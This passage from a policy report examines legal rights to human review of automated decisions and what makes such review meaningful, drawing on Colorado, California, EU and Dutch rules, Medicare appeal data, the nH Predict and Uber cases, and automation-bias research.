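Brazilian law lets people request a review of a solely automated decision, but it does not require a human to carry out the review. The original Article 20, from 2018, gave people the right to a review by a natural person. A provisional measure removed those words before the law took effect. Congress tried to restore human review in 2019, but President Bolsonaro vetoed it on the grounds that it would burden companies, especially start-ups, and interfere with credit analysis. A Brazilian lender can now answer a request by running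 the application through software again. That may catch a typing error or a technical fault, but if the model itself is biased, it will presumably produce the same refusal.

### Colorado's conditional right

SB 26-189 requires the deployer to notify a person within 30 days of an unfavourable decision that software materially influenced. The person can then ask for a review by somebody who has the authority to change the decision, looks at the underlying evidence and does not default to the software's output. All of this applies only "to the extent commercially reasonable", a phrase whose meaning depends largely on the rules the state's Department of Law adopted on 19 November 2026.

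Under the August draft, as the law firm Duane Morris describes it, a company that refuses a review has to prove with specific evidence that the review would be commercially unreasonable. Relevant factors include the harm to the person, whether the outcome is reversible, the cost, the company's size and whether qualified reviewers are available. If the decision severely and irreversibly denies someone a basic human need, the draft presumes that a review is reasonable. The company can rebut this by showing that the review is impossible or could not change the result. National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* reports that the adopted rules keep the burden of proof on the company.

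The draft gave companies 10 days to acknowledge a request and 45 days to complete the review. It also required them to suspend the unfavourable outcome in the meantime "where possible". National Law Review's *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus* reports that the October version would also pause the outcome while a company corrects the data. A pause could help a tenant facing a higher deposit or someone about to lose a bank account, but it does much less for job applicants. An employer could send the notice 30 days after the rejection and finish the review 45 days after the request, so even an applicant who requested a review the day the notice arrived might wait 75 days. By then the employer has probably filled the job and can argue that a review would be pointless.

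Some of the law's exceptions exclude people who have needed a human reviewer in the past. The law does not cover fraud prevention technology, including identity verification, so it would probably not help an unemployed person who is wrongly flagged by a fraud detection system or has no smartphone to prove their identity. It covers work only where there is, or may be, an employer-employee relationship, which leaves out most platform drivers. It also largely exempts health insurers and hospitals.

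Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and it creates no new right for individuals to sue. For the 2026-27 budget year, the legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 to implement it, assuming the work would take less than half of one employee's time.

Even that employee has to wait for now, because Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's earlier AI law, and in April 2026 the court approved an agreement that delays enforcement of that law and any replacement. According to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the rules to ask for an injunction, which gives it until 17 December. The attorney general can't enforce the law until 14 days after the court rules on that request. The wording quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine also bars enforcement for violations that "occurred or may occur" before that date. A landlord who ignores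 a request for review in January 2027 might therefore never face enforcement under this law, even if xAI loses.

Business groups are dissatisfied for a different reason. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, asks for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties. The Department had offered to concentrate at first on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw objected that this promise isn't binding and that companies can't plan around it. The promise doesn't help affected people much either, since quietly letting their requests lapse may be neither egregious nor provably intentional.

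### How many people appeal

American health insurance provides some of the best figures on how people use a right to reconsideration. Medicare Advantage plans are private plans that the government pays to cover older and disabled people. They often require prior authorisation, meaning the insurer must approve a treatment in advance. KFF, a health policy research organisation, found that the plans decided nearly 53 million prior authorisation requests in 2024 and fully or partly refused about 4.1 million (7.7 percent). Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5 percent of the refusals, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7 percent of the refusals that were appealed.

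Both rates had been almost the same in 2023. The figures include refusals that involved no software, so they are evidence about appeals in general, not specifically about algorithms.

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires most online platforms to let users complain about moderation decisions, such as the removal of a post, and platforms may not rely on automation alone to decide these complaints. Between 2024 and early 2026, users challenged about 165 million decisions, according to the European Commission, and platforms reversed about 30 percent of them, or nearly 50 million. Platforms make billions of moderation decisions, however, so users left nearly all of them unchallenged.

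Users can also take a dispute to an independent settlement body. In the first half of 2025, these bodies handled just over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52 percent of the cases they closed.

### What a reversal rate measures

It is natural to read the Medicare figures as proof that about 80 percent of refusals are wrong. They do not show that.

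Suppose an insurer issues 1,000 denials, patients appeal 100 of them, and reviewers reverse 80. If the reviewers decided every appeal correctly, 80 of the appealed denials were wrong and 20 were right. Nobody has reviewed the other 900, so the error rate across all 1,000 denials could be anywhere from 8 percent, if those 900 were all right, to 98 percent, if they were all wrong.

In general, if people appeal a share *a* of denials and reviewers reverse a share *r* of those, the error rate lies between

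*ar* and 1 − *a*(1 − *r*).

The gap between the two limits is 1 − *a*, the share of denials that nobody appealed. A different reversal rate shifts the range a little, but only more appeals can narrow it. If partial reversals count as errors, the range for Medicare Advantage denials in 2024 is about 9 to 98 percent.

The true figure is probably not near the top of the range, because people with strong cases have more reason to appeal and doctors are more likely to help them. But the patients with the strongest cases may also be the sickest, and it is hard to fight an insurer while recovering from a stroke. So nobody can assume that the unappealed denials were correct.

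The assumption that reviewers decide correctly is also doubtful. A reviewer may reverse a denial because the doctor has since sent a missing document, so the first decision may have been reasonable given what the insurer knew. An insurer may give in because paying is cheaper than arguing. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the settlement bodies for platform disputes, decides for the user by default if the platform does not supply the disputed content, so these rulings are weak evidence of whether the post broke the platform's rules. When a reviewer wrongly upholds a denial, the mistake is harder to see because the denial is counted as correct.

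A low reversal rate is also hard to interpret, since it could mean that the original decisions were good or that the reviewers approve whatever they are given. Participants at Colorado's rulemaking hearing in October 2026 asked whether a review is meaningful because of its independence and quality or because the reviewer changes the outcome, according to Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026). Judging reviews by their outcomes would be a mistake, because a reviewer could then meet the standard by reversing some decisions at random.

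A better way to find the error rate is to recheck denials that nobody appealed. The inspector general of the US health department did something similar for a 2022 report, in which physicians examined a random sample of denials from one week in June 2019 at 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers. About 13 percent of the refused prior authorisation requests met Medicare's coverage rules, so the insurers should have approved them. That is far below the 80 percent reversal rate. The 2019 figure can't establish the error rate for 2024, but it shows how misleading the reversal rate can be.

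The sample does not have to be large. If the insurer in the example picked 100 of the 900 unappealed denials at random and found 10 to be wrong, its best estimate would be 90 mistakes among the 900. Adding the 80 mistakes it already knew about would bring the total to 170, or 17 percent of all denials. Allowing for sampling error, the range would be roughly 12 to 24 percent, compared with 8 to 98 percent without the sample.

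On that estimate, appeals would have corrected 80 mistakes and left 90 in place, even with perfect reviewers, because those 90 people's files never reached a reviewer. The insurer also has little financial reason to find them, since an organisation that saves money on each wrong refusal can tolerate a very high reversal rate if only one person in nine appeals. In 2024, about 91 of every 100 Medicare Advantage refusals stood, mostly because no one appealed.

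### The nH Predict lawsuit

The best-known lawsuit about software and care denials also relies on a reversal rate. In November 2023, the families of two deceased patients sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota over its use of nH Predict, a tool from naviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought in 2020. The tool compares a patient with millions of earlier ones to predict how long they will need care, for instance in a nursing home after a hospital stay. Gene Lokken, one of the two deceased patients, was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle. According to the complaint, the insurer stopped paying for his therapy after 19 days, though his doctors thought he needed more, and his family then paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month for about a year of care.

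The plaintiffs allege that the tool has an error rate of over 90 percent, because patients who appeal its denials win more than 90 percent of the time. They also allege that only about 0.2 percent of patients appeal. With these two numbers, the formula gives an error rate between 0.18 and 99.98 percent, so the appeals that patients win are nearly worthless as a measure of the tool's overall error rate. But the low appeal rate greatly strengthens the criticism that an insurer could rely on a bad tool for years and hardly ever have to correct the results.

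These patients also have less time to appeal than most. When a plan decides to stop paying for a nursing home, the patient may get only two days' notice and normally has to request a fast appeal by noon the day before coverage ends. A patient who loses the appeal or misses the deadline has to leave or start paying.

UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. It describes the tool as a guide that helps staff and families plan care, which would make it decision support. Reporters at the health news site STAT found in 2023 that managers had set employees a target of keeping patients' stays within 1 percent of the length the tool predicted. If that is accurate, employees could only rarely overrule the tool.

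In February 2025, the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He excused the plaintiffs from having to complete Medicare's appeals process first, and allowed the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith to continue, without deciding whether the allegations are true. The contract claim survived because UnitedHealth had told patients in its own documents that clinical staff and physicians would make these decisions. To decide that claim, the court needs to find out whether the doctors and nurses made the decisions themselves, and it can do so without working out how often nH Predict was wrong.

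## What makes a human review meaningful

A court has to look at the conditions UnitedHealth's clinicians worked under to know whether they made the decisions themselves. Regulators in several places have published similar lists of such conditions, and the easiest way to see what the lists require is to apply them to one job.

Suppose the retailer with 4,000 applications for warehouse work gives a recruiter one 7.5-hour day to confirm 600 of the rejections its software recommends. She has 45 seconds for each applicant if she takes no breaks. Her screen shows the score in red next to a "confirm" button, and she has to click to see the application itself. She can override the software if she writes down a reason. The retailer sends the rejection emails that night.

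The fullest guidance is the Dutch Data Protection Authority's consultation draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025). It covers the people who review decisions, the technology and its design, the process around them, and governance, meaning how the organisation keeps responsibility for the result. The final version of July 2025 has the same four parts, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*.

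The British equivalent is not final. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, opened a consultation on its draft in March 2026, and Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reported that the final text would follow in the summer. But the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), dated 13 November, still described the regulator's guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. The draft will also inform a statutory code that courts will have to take into account, though the code is unlikely to take effect before 2027.

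### Authority to change the outcome

The recruiter has an override button, so she formally has the authority that the California and Colorado rules require. The Dutch Data Protection Authority also asks whether reviewers use their authority when they should, and what happens to them if they do. In one of its examples, a manager gets an automated alert about an underperforming employee and immediately sees that the software has flagged the wrong person, but nobody has ever told the manager how to correct the record.

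Polish job centres had a similar problem on a larger scale. Between 2014 and 2019 they used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into categories. Advisers could formally override the algorithm's choice, but they often couldn't do so effectively. Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* lists heavy workloads and unclear guidelines among the reasons. A handbook for advisers also stated that the system recorded every change, and a trainer warned some advisers that they would have to explain themselves to the ministry.

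Evidence that a reviewer has real authority includes a job description that mentions overriding, a log of overrides, and how the people who made them were later treated. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), written for EU institutions, includes the first two. A low override rate, like a low reversal rate on appeal, proves little by itself.

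Overriding a rejection also takes the recruiter more time than confirming it. Suppose that 60 of the 600 rejections are wrong and that writing up an override takes four minutes. If she corrects all 60, the paperwork takes four hours, which leaves her 21 seconds to look at each application. If she confirms everything, she keeps her 45 seconds. The retailer could remove this imbalance by requiring her to write reasons for confirmations too. The Dutch Data Protection Authority expects reviewers to be able to justify either choice, but writing 600 justifications would take far longer than a day.

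### Competence

A reviewer has to understand both the subject and the software. The recruiter probably knows the subject well enough if she has hired warehouse staff before, and a simple check is whether she could make these decisions without the software. She should also know roughly how the software calculates its scores, how often it makes mistakes, and which groups it tends to score lower. Some decisions, such as medical ones, may need a team because no one person can master both the subject and the software.

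A training certificate is weak evidence that a person's reviews are meaningful. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, which reports on British employers' use of recruitment software, includes a case study of a manager who was trained to review every score. The manager looks closely at the candidates marked green but only glances at those marked red before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated.

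Planting errors gives better evidence. The Dutch Data Protection Authority suggests occasionally showing reviewers deliberately misleading outputs to see whether they object. If the retailer hid 20 invented, clearly suitable applicants among the 600 and the recruiter confirmed all 20 rejections, the retailer could be fairly sure that she catches fewer than one in seven mistakes of that kind, because someone who caught one in seven would miss all 20 less than 5 percent of the time. A good result may not last, because, as the EDPS points out, a software update can make a reviewer's earlier training obsolete.

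### Information beyond the score

A recruiter who sees only a score of 41 can't tell why it might be wrong. Reviewers need the facts behind the score, and often facts that the software never had. In another Dutch example, software flags a warehouse employee as an underperformer for clocking in late, and a human notices that the employee had a dentist's appointment that day. An algorithm can also flag an empty address field as suspicious when the person has a protected address.

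The application form gives the recruiter more information than the score does. But if the software has already processed the form, she adds something only by interpreting it differently, for instance by recognising that an odd job title describes warehouse work. To learn anything new, she would have to phone the applicant, which she can't do in 45 seconds.

The California and Colorado rules both require the reviewer to consider more than the automated system's output. For reviews that someone requests after a decision, the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) recommends giving the reviewer the original facts and requiring them to consider any new evidence the person sends.

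The retailer's logs can show that the recruiter opened a form, but not that she read it. A note that mentions something specific from the application is better evidence. But more information does not always improve a review. The Dutch Data Protection Authority warns that too much data can overwhelm reviewers, that reviewers have their own biases, and that a request for further details can be a heavy burden on the person who receives it.

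### Enough time

No regulator has set a minimum time for a review. The Dutch regulator says no ideal figure exists because the time needed depends on the decision. It asks how many cases a reviewer handles in a day and whether they have a quota to meet. The EDPS recommends a maximum workload per shift.

If a proper reading takes five minutes, the recruiter can get through 90 applications in her day, and the other 510 go unread. If she reads 60 properly, that takes five hours, and the remaining 540 get less than 17 seconds each. The average is 45 seconds in both cases, so a company that wants to prove its reviewers have enough time should produce records of the time spent on each file.

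In the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the regulator takes the view that human involvement has to be meaningful for every decision, so spot checks are not enough. Most of the British employers it looked at believed they were only using decision support because hiring managers saw the scores and picked the candidates. But the ICO often found signs that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates.

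Some cases take only a few seconds to review. If the job requires a forklift licence and 400 of the 600 applicants have none, the recruiter can confirm each of those rejections in five seconds and spend just over two minutes on each of the others. The ICO's draft suggests that applying a simple rule of this kind may not count as a decision by the software, because a human made the decision when they set the rule. The other 200 applicants are harder to review because someone has to judge whether each would be good at the job.

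### Independence from the first decision

If a rejected applicant complains, someone other than the recruiter should review the case, so that the recruiter isn't judging her own work. The ICO asks for a suitably qualified reviewer but does not explicitly require someone other than the original decision-maker.

Even a new reviewer may be influenced by the software. People tend to judge later information against whatever they saw first, an effect called anchoring, and this screen shows a red number first. The Dutch Data Protection Authority suggests letting reviewers decide some cases before they see the software's answer and then comparing the results. Suppose the retailer splits the 600 applications at random into two groups, shows the recruiter scores for only one group, and gives her the same amount of time for each application. She rejects 70 percent of the applicants when she can't see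 scores and 99 percent when she can. Because the two groups are otherwise alike, the scores almost certainly account for the difference.

For decisions with serious effects, the EDPS recommends that more than one person check each case independently and that the organisation record how often they disagree. A second reviewer helps only by catching mistakes the first one misses. If each misses 80 percent of the wrong rejections for unrelated reasons, together they miss 64 percent. They still miss 80 percent if both overlook the same ones because they trust the red number.

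### Involvement before the outcome takes effect

The ICO requires a human to be involved before the organisation applies the decision and while the result can still change. Designing the software or typing in the data does not count as involvement. The recruiter does well on this condition because the emails go out after she has finished her review.

Time stamps usually show whether an organisation met this condition. But a review that comes before the email can still be too late. If the retailer filled all 40 jobs that morning, the recruiter can't get anyone hired by overriding a rejection.

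Review on request comes too late to meet this condition, because even a careful review afterwards doesn't make the original decision any less automated. The ICO calls such review "human intervention", to distinguish it from the "human involvement" that keeps a decision from being solely automated.

### The Uber and Ola rulings in Amsterdam

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on three cases that drivers had brought against Uber and its competitor Ola. In one, Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts for alleged fraud, and the court had to decide whether the human review Uber described was real. Uber argued that its software only flagged suspicious behaviour, and that a specialised team in Kraków then investigated and two employees had to agree before Uber deactivated an account. A lower court had accepted this argument in 2021.

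The appeal court held that Uber had failed to show that the human role was much more than symbolic. Uber had not made clear what qualifications and knowledge the employees had, and there was no sign that anyone had spoken to the drivers before deciding.

Of the conditions above, Uber described the employees' authority and the timing of their work, but the court wanted evidence of competence and information. The court expected Uber to provide that evidence, which is sensible because a driver can't find out what happened in an office in Kraków. The retailer would also lack that evidence if its only record were 600 clicks by one recruiter.

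The Ola case involved less argument about the quality of review. The lower court had already found that no human took part before Ola's software deducted money from drivers' pay for trips it classified as invalid. The appeal court also ordered Ola to explain how it used fraud probability scores and earnings profiles in automated decisions about drivers.

### California's "No Robo Bosses Act"

California will require employers to meet some of these conditions from 1 July 2027 under SB 947, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026. According to National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'*, an employer may not rely solely on software to discipline or dismiss someone. An employer that "primarily relies" on the software's output must have a human corroborate the decision, and can't use the output if the reviewer fails to corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete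 or misleading.

In an example from National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills*, software examines time cards and flags an employee for chronic absence. The reviewer opens the employee's file and finds they were on legally protected leave, so the employer can't dismiss them based on the software's output.

The reviewer in this example solved the problem by looking at the employee's file, but the law does not always require that. A reviewer may corroborate the decision with the data behind the output *or* with other relevant information, such as personnel files and witness interviews. A reviewer who checked only the time cards would find the absences and could corroborate the dismissal. An earlier version of the bill, described in a California Legislature analysis, would have made this shortcut harder by requiring an independent investigation.

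The law also does not define "primarily relies". An employer that considers the software one factor among several can conclude that it does not owe the employee corroboration or the written notice that the law otherwise requires after the decision. The employee may then never learn that software was involved.

This makes enforcement difficult. ITPro's *California bans firing by 'robo boss'* (2026) reports that the labor commissioner, the attorney general and local prosecutors will enforce the law. A dismissed worker may therefore have to persuade a public official to investigate, possibly without the notice that would have been the best evidence. National Law Review still expects employers to face a significant risk of litigation, and some of it will probably involve disputes about "primarily relies."

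SB 947 would not help the 600 applicants because it doesn't cover hiring. The broader bill that Newsom vetoed in 2025 would have covered independent contractors and nearly all employment decisions, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act starts with the company that builds the software. Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk systems, including those for recruitment, so that people can effectively oversee them. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to

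- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

Article 14 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. EU or national lawmakers can waive the second verification if they consider it disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can do some of the worst damage.

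The list covers authority and competence well but doesn't explicitly include time, and a reviewer who is aware of automation bias may still be unable to resist it. Even if a vendor provides a clear screen, good instructions and a working override button, the retailer could still give its recruiter 600 files a day. Article 26 partly fills this gap by requiring deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. Whether "support" includes enough time is debatable.

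The EU has postponed the duties for recruitment and other listed uses, including Article 14, to December 2027, so the argument cannot apply before then.

### Four conditions from philosophy

Sterz, Baum and colleagues, in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk and identify four conditions a person needs to meet to do that. These conditions overlap with the regulators' lists.

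| Condition | What the overseer needs | Closest conditions in the guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The ability to change the system's behaviour or its effects | Authority, involvement before the effect |
| Epistemic access | Sufficient knowledge of the situation, the system and the possible effects | Competence, information, time |
| Self-control | The ability to act on their own judgement | Time, and partly independence |
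| Fitting intentions | The aim of reducing the risks they are there to reduce | No direct equivalent |

On their account, the first three also make a person morally responsible for an outcome. If the recruiter rejects a good applicant because she had 45 seconds and a red number, she lacked the knowledge to do better, so most of the blame belongs to whoever set the workload. The Dutch Data Protection Authority similarly warns organisations against shifting responsibility for the whole process onto reviewers.

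A reviewer can have every formal power and still fail for lack of self-control. Late in the afternoon, the recruiter may suspect that an application deserves a second look but press "confirm" anyway because she is tired, even though she has the same authority and information as she had in the morning.

The fourth condition differs most from the others, because a reviewer with plenty of time, knowledge and power could use all three to save the company money. The Dutch draft comes close to this problem with its example of an intermediary that handles insurance claims. The intermediary tells its reviewers not to decide for policyholders too often, even though they might know exactly which claims are valid.

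Nobody can inspect a reviewer's intentions, but a regulator can inspect instructions, targets and bonuses, which are reasonable evidence of what the organisation wants its reviewers to do. Words such as "sufficient" don't provide a threshold, so the four conditions can explain why 45 seconds is worse than five minutes but can't settle whether five minutes is enough.

Reviewing the 600 applications at five minutes each would take 50 hours, or nearly seven working days. If the retailer does not want to pay for that, it can treat the rejections as automated and apply the legal safeguards, as the ICO suggests to British employers in the same position.

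## Why people accept wrong machine advice

Even if the retailer paid for those seven working days, so that its recruiter could read every application with the authority, knowledge and time that regulators ask for, she might still confirm a wrong rejection because the software recommended it. This tendency is called automation bias. Researchers first described it in aviation, where people sometimes trusted the automation over working instruments in front of them.

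### Acting on wrong advice and missing what the system missed

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on wrong advice, and an omission error is overlooking a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, when hospital software checks for dangerous drug combinations, a doctor who cancels a safe prescription because of a false warning makes a commission error, while one who prescribes a dangerous combination because no warning appeared makes an omission error. The psychologist Kathleen Mosier and her colleagues, whose definition *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes, traced both errors to people's habit of using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

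Mosier and Linda Skitka demonstrated both errors in flight simulations in the 1990s. Participants monitored instruments, some with an automated aid that was usually right and some without one. Those with the aid missed events that it failed to announce, and did worse at monitoring than those without it. They also followed its wrong instructions when reliable gauges contradicted it. Skitka and her colleagues concluded, in a passage quoted in *Black Box Warning*, that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information or to think hard about what they have.

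Most of the recent experiments give a recommendation for every case, so they measure only commission errors and leave out a large part of the problem. An investigator who reviews only the claims that fraud software flags will never see fraudulent claims that the software cleared, and nothing on the screen prompts them to look.

### How to count the errors

Researchers usually measure automation bias by how often people who judged a case correctly on their own switch to the wrong answer after receiving wrong advice. This excludes mistakes people would have made anyway.

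An experiment with doctors shows that the choice of denominator matters a great deal. Forty clinicians from 20 hospitals looked for a torn knee ligament on 200 MRI scans. Each clinician read every scan twice, once with an AI diagnosis and once without, in random order and at least two weeks apart, which produced 8,000 pairs of judgements. In 132 pairs, the clinician was right without the AI but wrong when shown a wrong AI diagnosis.

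| The 132 switches as a share of | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All judgements made with AI | 8,000 | 1.7% |
| All mistakes made with AI | 290 | 45.5% |
| Correct judgements that then met wrong advice | about 556 | about 24% |

The 45.5 percent is high partly because the AI had removed so many other mistakes, raising average accuracy from 87.2 to 96.4 percent. The 24 percent is the usual measure, and it is the most informative of the three for a person affected by the decision because it estimates how often wrong advice misleads a reviewer who would otherwise have got the case right.

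Even that figure probably includes some clinicians who would have changed their minds without the AI's advice. When the AI was right, clinicians who had been right alone switched to a wrong answer only about 0.4 percent of the time. But the scans that fooled the AI may also have been harder for people, who would then change their answers more often on a second reading.

Published rates of accepting wrong advice often use different denominators. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) report 7 percent among pathologists, or 38 switches out of all 560 estimates made with AI, including those where the AI did no harm. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with radiology residents, counts every answer that matches a wrong suggestion, whatever the resident would have said alone. These figures are poor evidence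 that pathologists are more careful than knee specialists.

### The effort of checking

People can usually accept advice with one click, but checking it takes work. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this extra effort matters in an experiment with 2,784 people recruited online. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites the experiment.

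Each participant saw ten tables from company reports. Each table had a sentence above it, such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and the participant had to mark the number right or wrong. The researchers had written the sentences themselves, without an AI, and planted errors in some of them. Half of the participants also had to find and type the right number whenever they marked one wrong.

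Having to supply the right number made people more reluctant to object, so they let more errors through but also left more correct numbers alone. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68 percent against 66, but the difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for other factors. Similar overall accuracy is little reassurance if the reviewer's job is to catch wrong rejections, because the errors she lets through and the correct decisions she leaves alone affect different people.

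Some errors were also much harder to catch than others. Participants caught 82 percent of the numbers with wrong digits and about 77 percent of those taken from the wrong row or column, but only 31 percent of the errors that required understanding the accounting rules. Not all of these misses were automation bias, since someone who doesn't understand the rules can't tell whether the AI followed them. But people also defer more to a system when its output is harder to verify, according to a 2026 review of medical education, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*.

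The doctors reading knee scans also seem to have saved effort. With AI, their average time per scan fell from 14.0 to 9.4 seconds. General orthopaedic clinicians went from 16.1 seconds to 8.9, while the sports medicine experts, who were already fast, hardly changed. The general clinicians also became far more accurate, but they had less time to notice when the AI was wrong. In hiring, *Check the box!* found that the quality of decisions depended on how thoroughly people verified the AI's output.

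### Anchoring on the machine's number

When advice comes as a number, anchoring can pull a reviewer's judgement towards it without replacing that judgement completely. Researchers often measure this pull as the weight of advice. If *I* is a person's initial estimate, *A* the advice and *F* the final estimate, the weight is

(*F* − *I*) / (*A* − *I*).

If a pathologist first estimates that 40 percent of the cells in a sample are tumour cells, then sees an AI estimate of 60 percent and settles on 50, the pathologist has given the advice a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, and 1 means adopting it.

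Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to make such estimates for 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI estimate on the screen. Using a statistical model based on the same idea, they found that the AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own earlier estimate.

Giving advice an average weight of about one half can be sensible or a sign of poor judgement, depending on whether the person can tell which advice is bad. Averaging two estimates is sensible if they are independent and equally good. People who get advice from other humans tend to move only about 30 percent of the way towards it, which is often too little. The AI also improved the pathologists' performance overall. The weighting becomes a problem when bad advice counts as much as good advice, as happened in the 38 cases where an expert gave up a correct estimate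 for a wrong one.

### Divided attention and learned trust

Reviewers usually have other tasks as well. Someone who has to monitor several things at once will reasonably give less attention to the one a machine is already monitoring. Rosbach and colleagues note that most earlier research found automation bias in people doing several tasks at once. It also occurs in people with only one task, such as the doctors with the knee scans, so removing distractions would not be enough to prevent it.

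After several hundred correct recommendations, a reviewer has good reason to trust the next one, and checking it starts to feel like wasted effort. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera found that people made more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, used this kind of trust in the design of their experiment. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious the image looks. They saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the product credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review published in October 2026, gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

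| Radiologist's experience | With a correct suggestion | With a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These are some of the largest effects in the literature, but the table compares wrong advice with right advice rather than with no advice, so the difference combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the help from correct ones. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes another 2023 experiment, led by Sarah Jabbour, that measured clinicians against a baseline. Advice from systematically biased AI models lowered their accuracy by a little over 11 percentage points.

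It is also unclear how quickly people learn to trust a system. Beck and colleagues made the first three suggestions all correct for some participants and all incorrect for others, but this had no noticeable effect on how they handled the next seven. Three examples may be too few to change people's trust. People may also trust or distrust a system before they use it. About 1,200 of the participants had answered questions about AI a week earlier, and those who liked AI more missed more of the system's errors. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that an applicant's chances can differ considerably between two equally qualified reviewers with different attitudes to AI.

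### Why rare errors are the hardest to catch

Effort and trust both make rare errors harder to catch, but another problem would affect even a perfectly rational reviewer. In an invented example, a reviewer checks 1,000 yes-or-no decisions. Her own judgment is correct in 90 percent of cases, both where the software was right and where it was wrong. The table shows how often she disagrees with the software.

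| Software's error rate | Disagrees when software is wrong | Disagrees when software is right | Share of disagreements where she is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 180 of 200 | 80 of 800 | 69% |
| 10% | 90 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 50% |
| 1% | 9 of 10 | 99 of 990 | 8% |

With the worst software, the reviewer should override it whenever she disagrees, because she then corrects 180 errors and introduces 80. With the best software, the same policy corrects nine of the ten errors but introduces 99. If she must either always or never act on her doubts about the best software, she should never act on them, even though this leaves all ten errors in place, including the nine she noticed.

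This is the base-rate effect that made most of the lender's refusals wrong in the earlier example. If *q* is the reviewer's accuracy and *e* the software's error rate, the share of disagreements in which she is right is

*qe* / (*qe* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *e*)).

It exceeds one half only if *q* is greater than 1 − *e*, that is, if she is more accurate than the software. The calculation gives both kinds of mistake equal weight. If a wrong refusal does far more harm than a wrong approval, she may be justified in overriding refusals even when she is probably wrong.

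Otherwise she needs new evidence about the disputed cases, such as a phone call to the applicant. If each call takes five minutes and settles the case, she spends nine hours on her 108 disagreements with the best software and corrects nine errors, or one per hour. With the worst software, each correction takes about seven minutes. A manager could easily decide from those figures that the calls aren't worth making.

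When errors are rare, a reviewer also gets little practice at catching them. At an error rate of 1 percent, someone who checks 50 decisions a day will see no errors on about 60 percent of days. On those days, careful and careless work look the same to both her and her employer.

### Algorithm aversion

People can also make the opposite mistake and reject machine advice even when it is right, a tendency called algorithm aversion. Beck and colleagues cite research by Dietvorst and others in 2015, which found that people turn against an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even if it still outperforms humans. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) give the example of the American warship USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme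 stress, rejected the identification.

A reviewer who handles hundreds of cases can easily accept wrong advice in some and reject correct advice in others. Suppose the recruiter follows the software when she is unsure and her own view when she is confident. This rule is reasonable, but she will still accept bad advice when she is unsure and reject good advice when she is confident but mistaken. Her behaviour can also change over time. She may approve the software's rejections for months with little scrutiny, discover an embarrassing mistake, and spend the next few weeks overriding rejections that were correct.

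General suspicion therefore doesn't solve the problem. In the experiment with the emissions tables, people with a low opinion of AI caught more of its errors, but they also marked correct numbers as wrong more often. They were more accurate overall, but more than half of the scored suggestions in that task were wrong. With a system that is usually right, the same suspicion could easily do more harm than good.

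### Cadets and civilians

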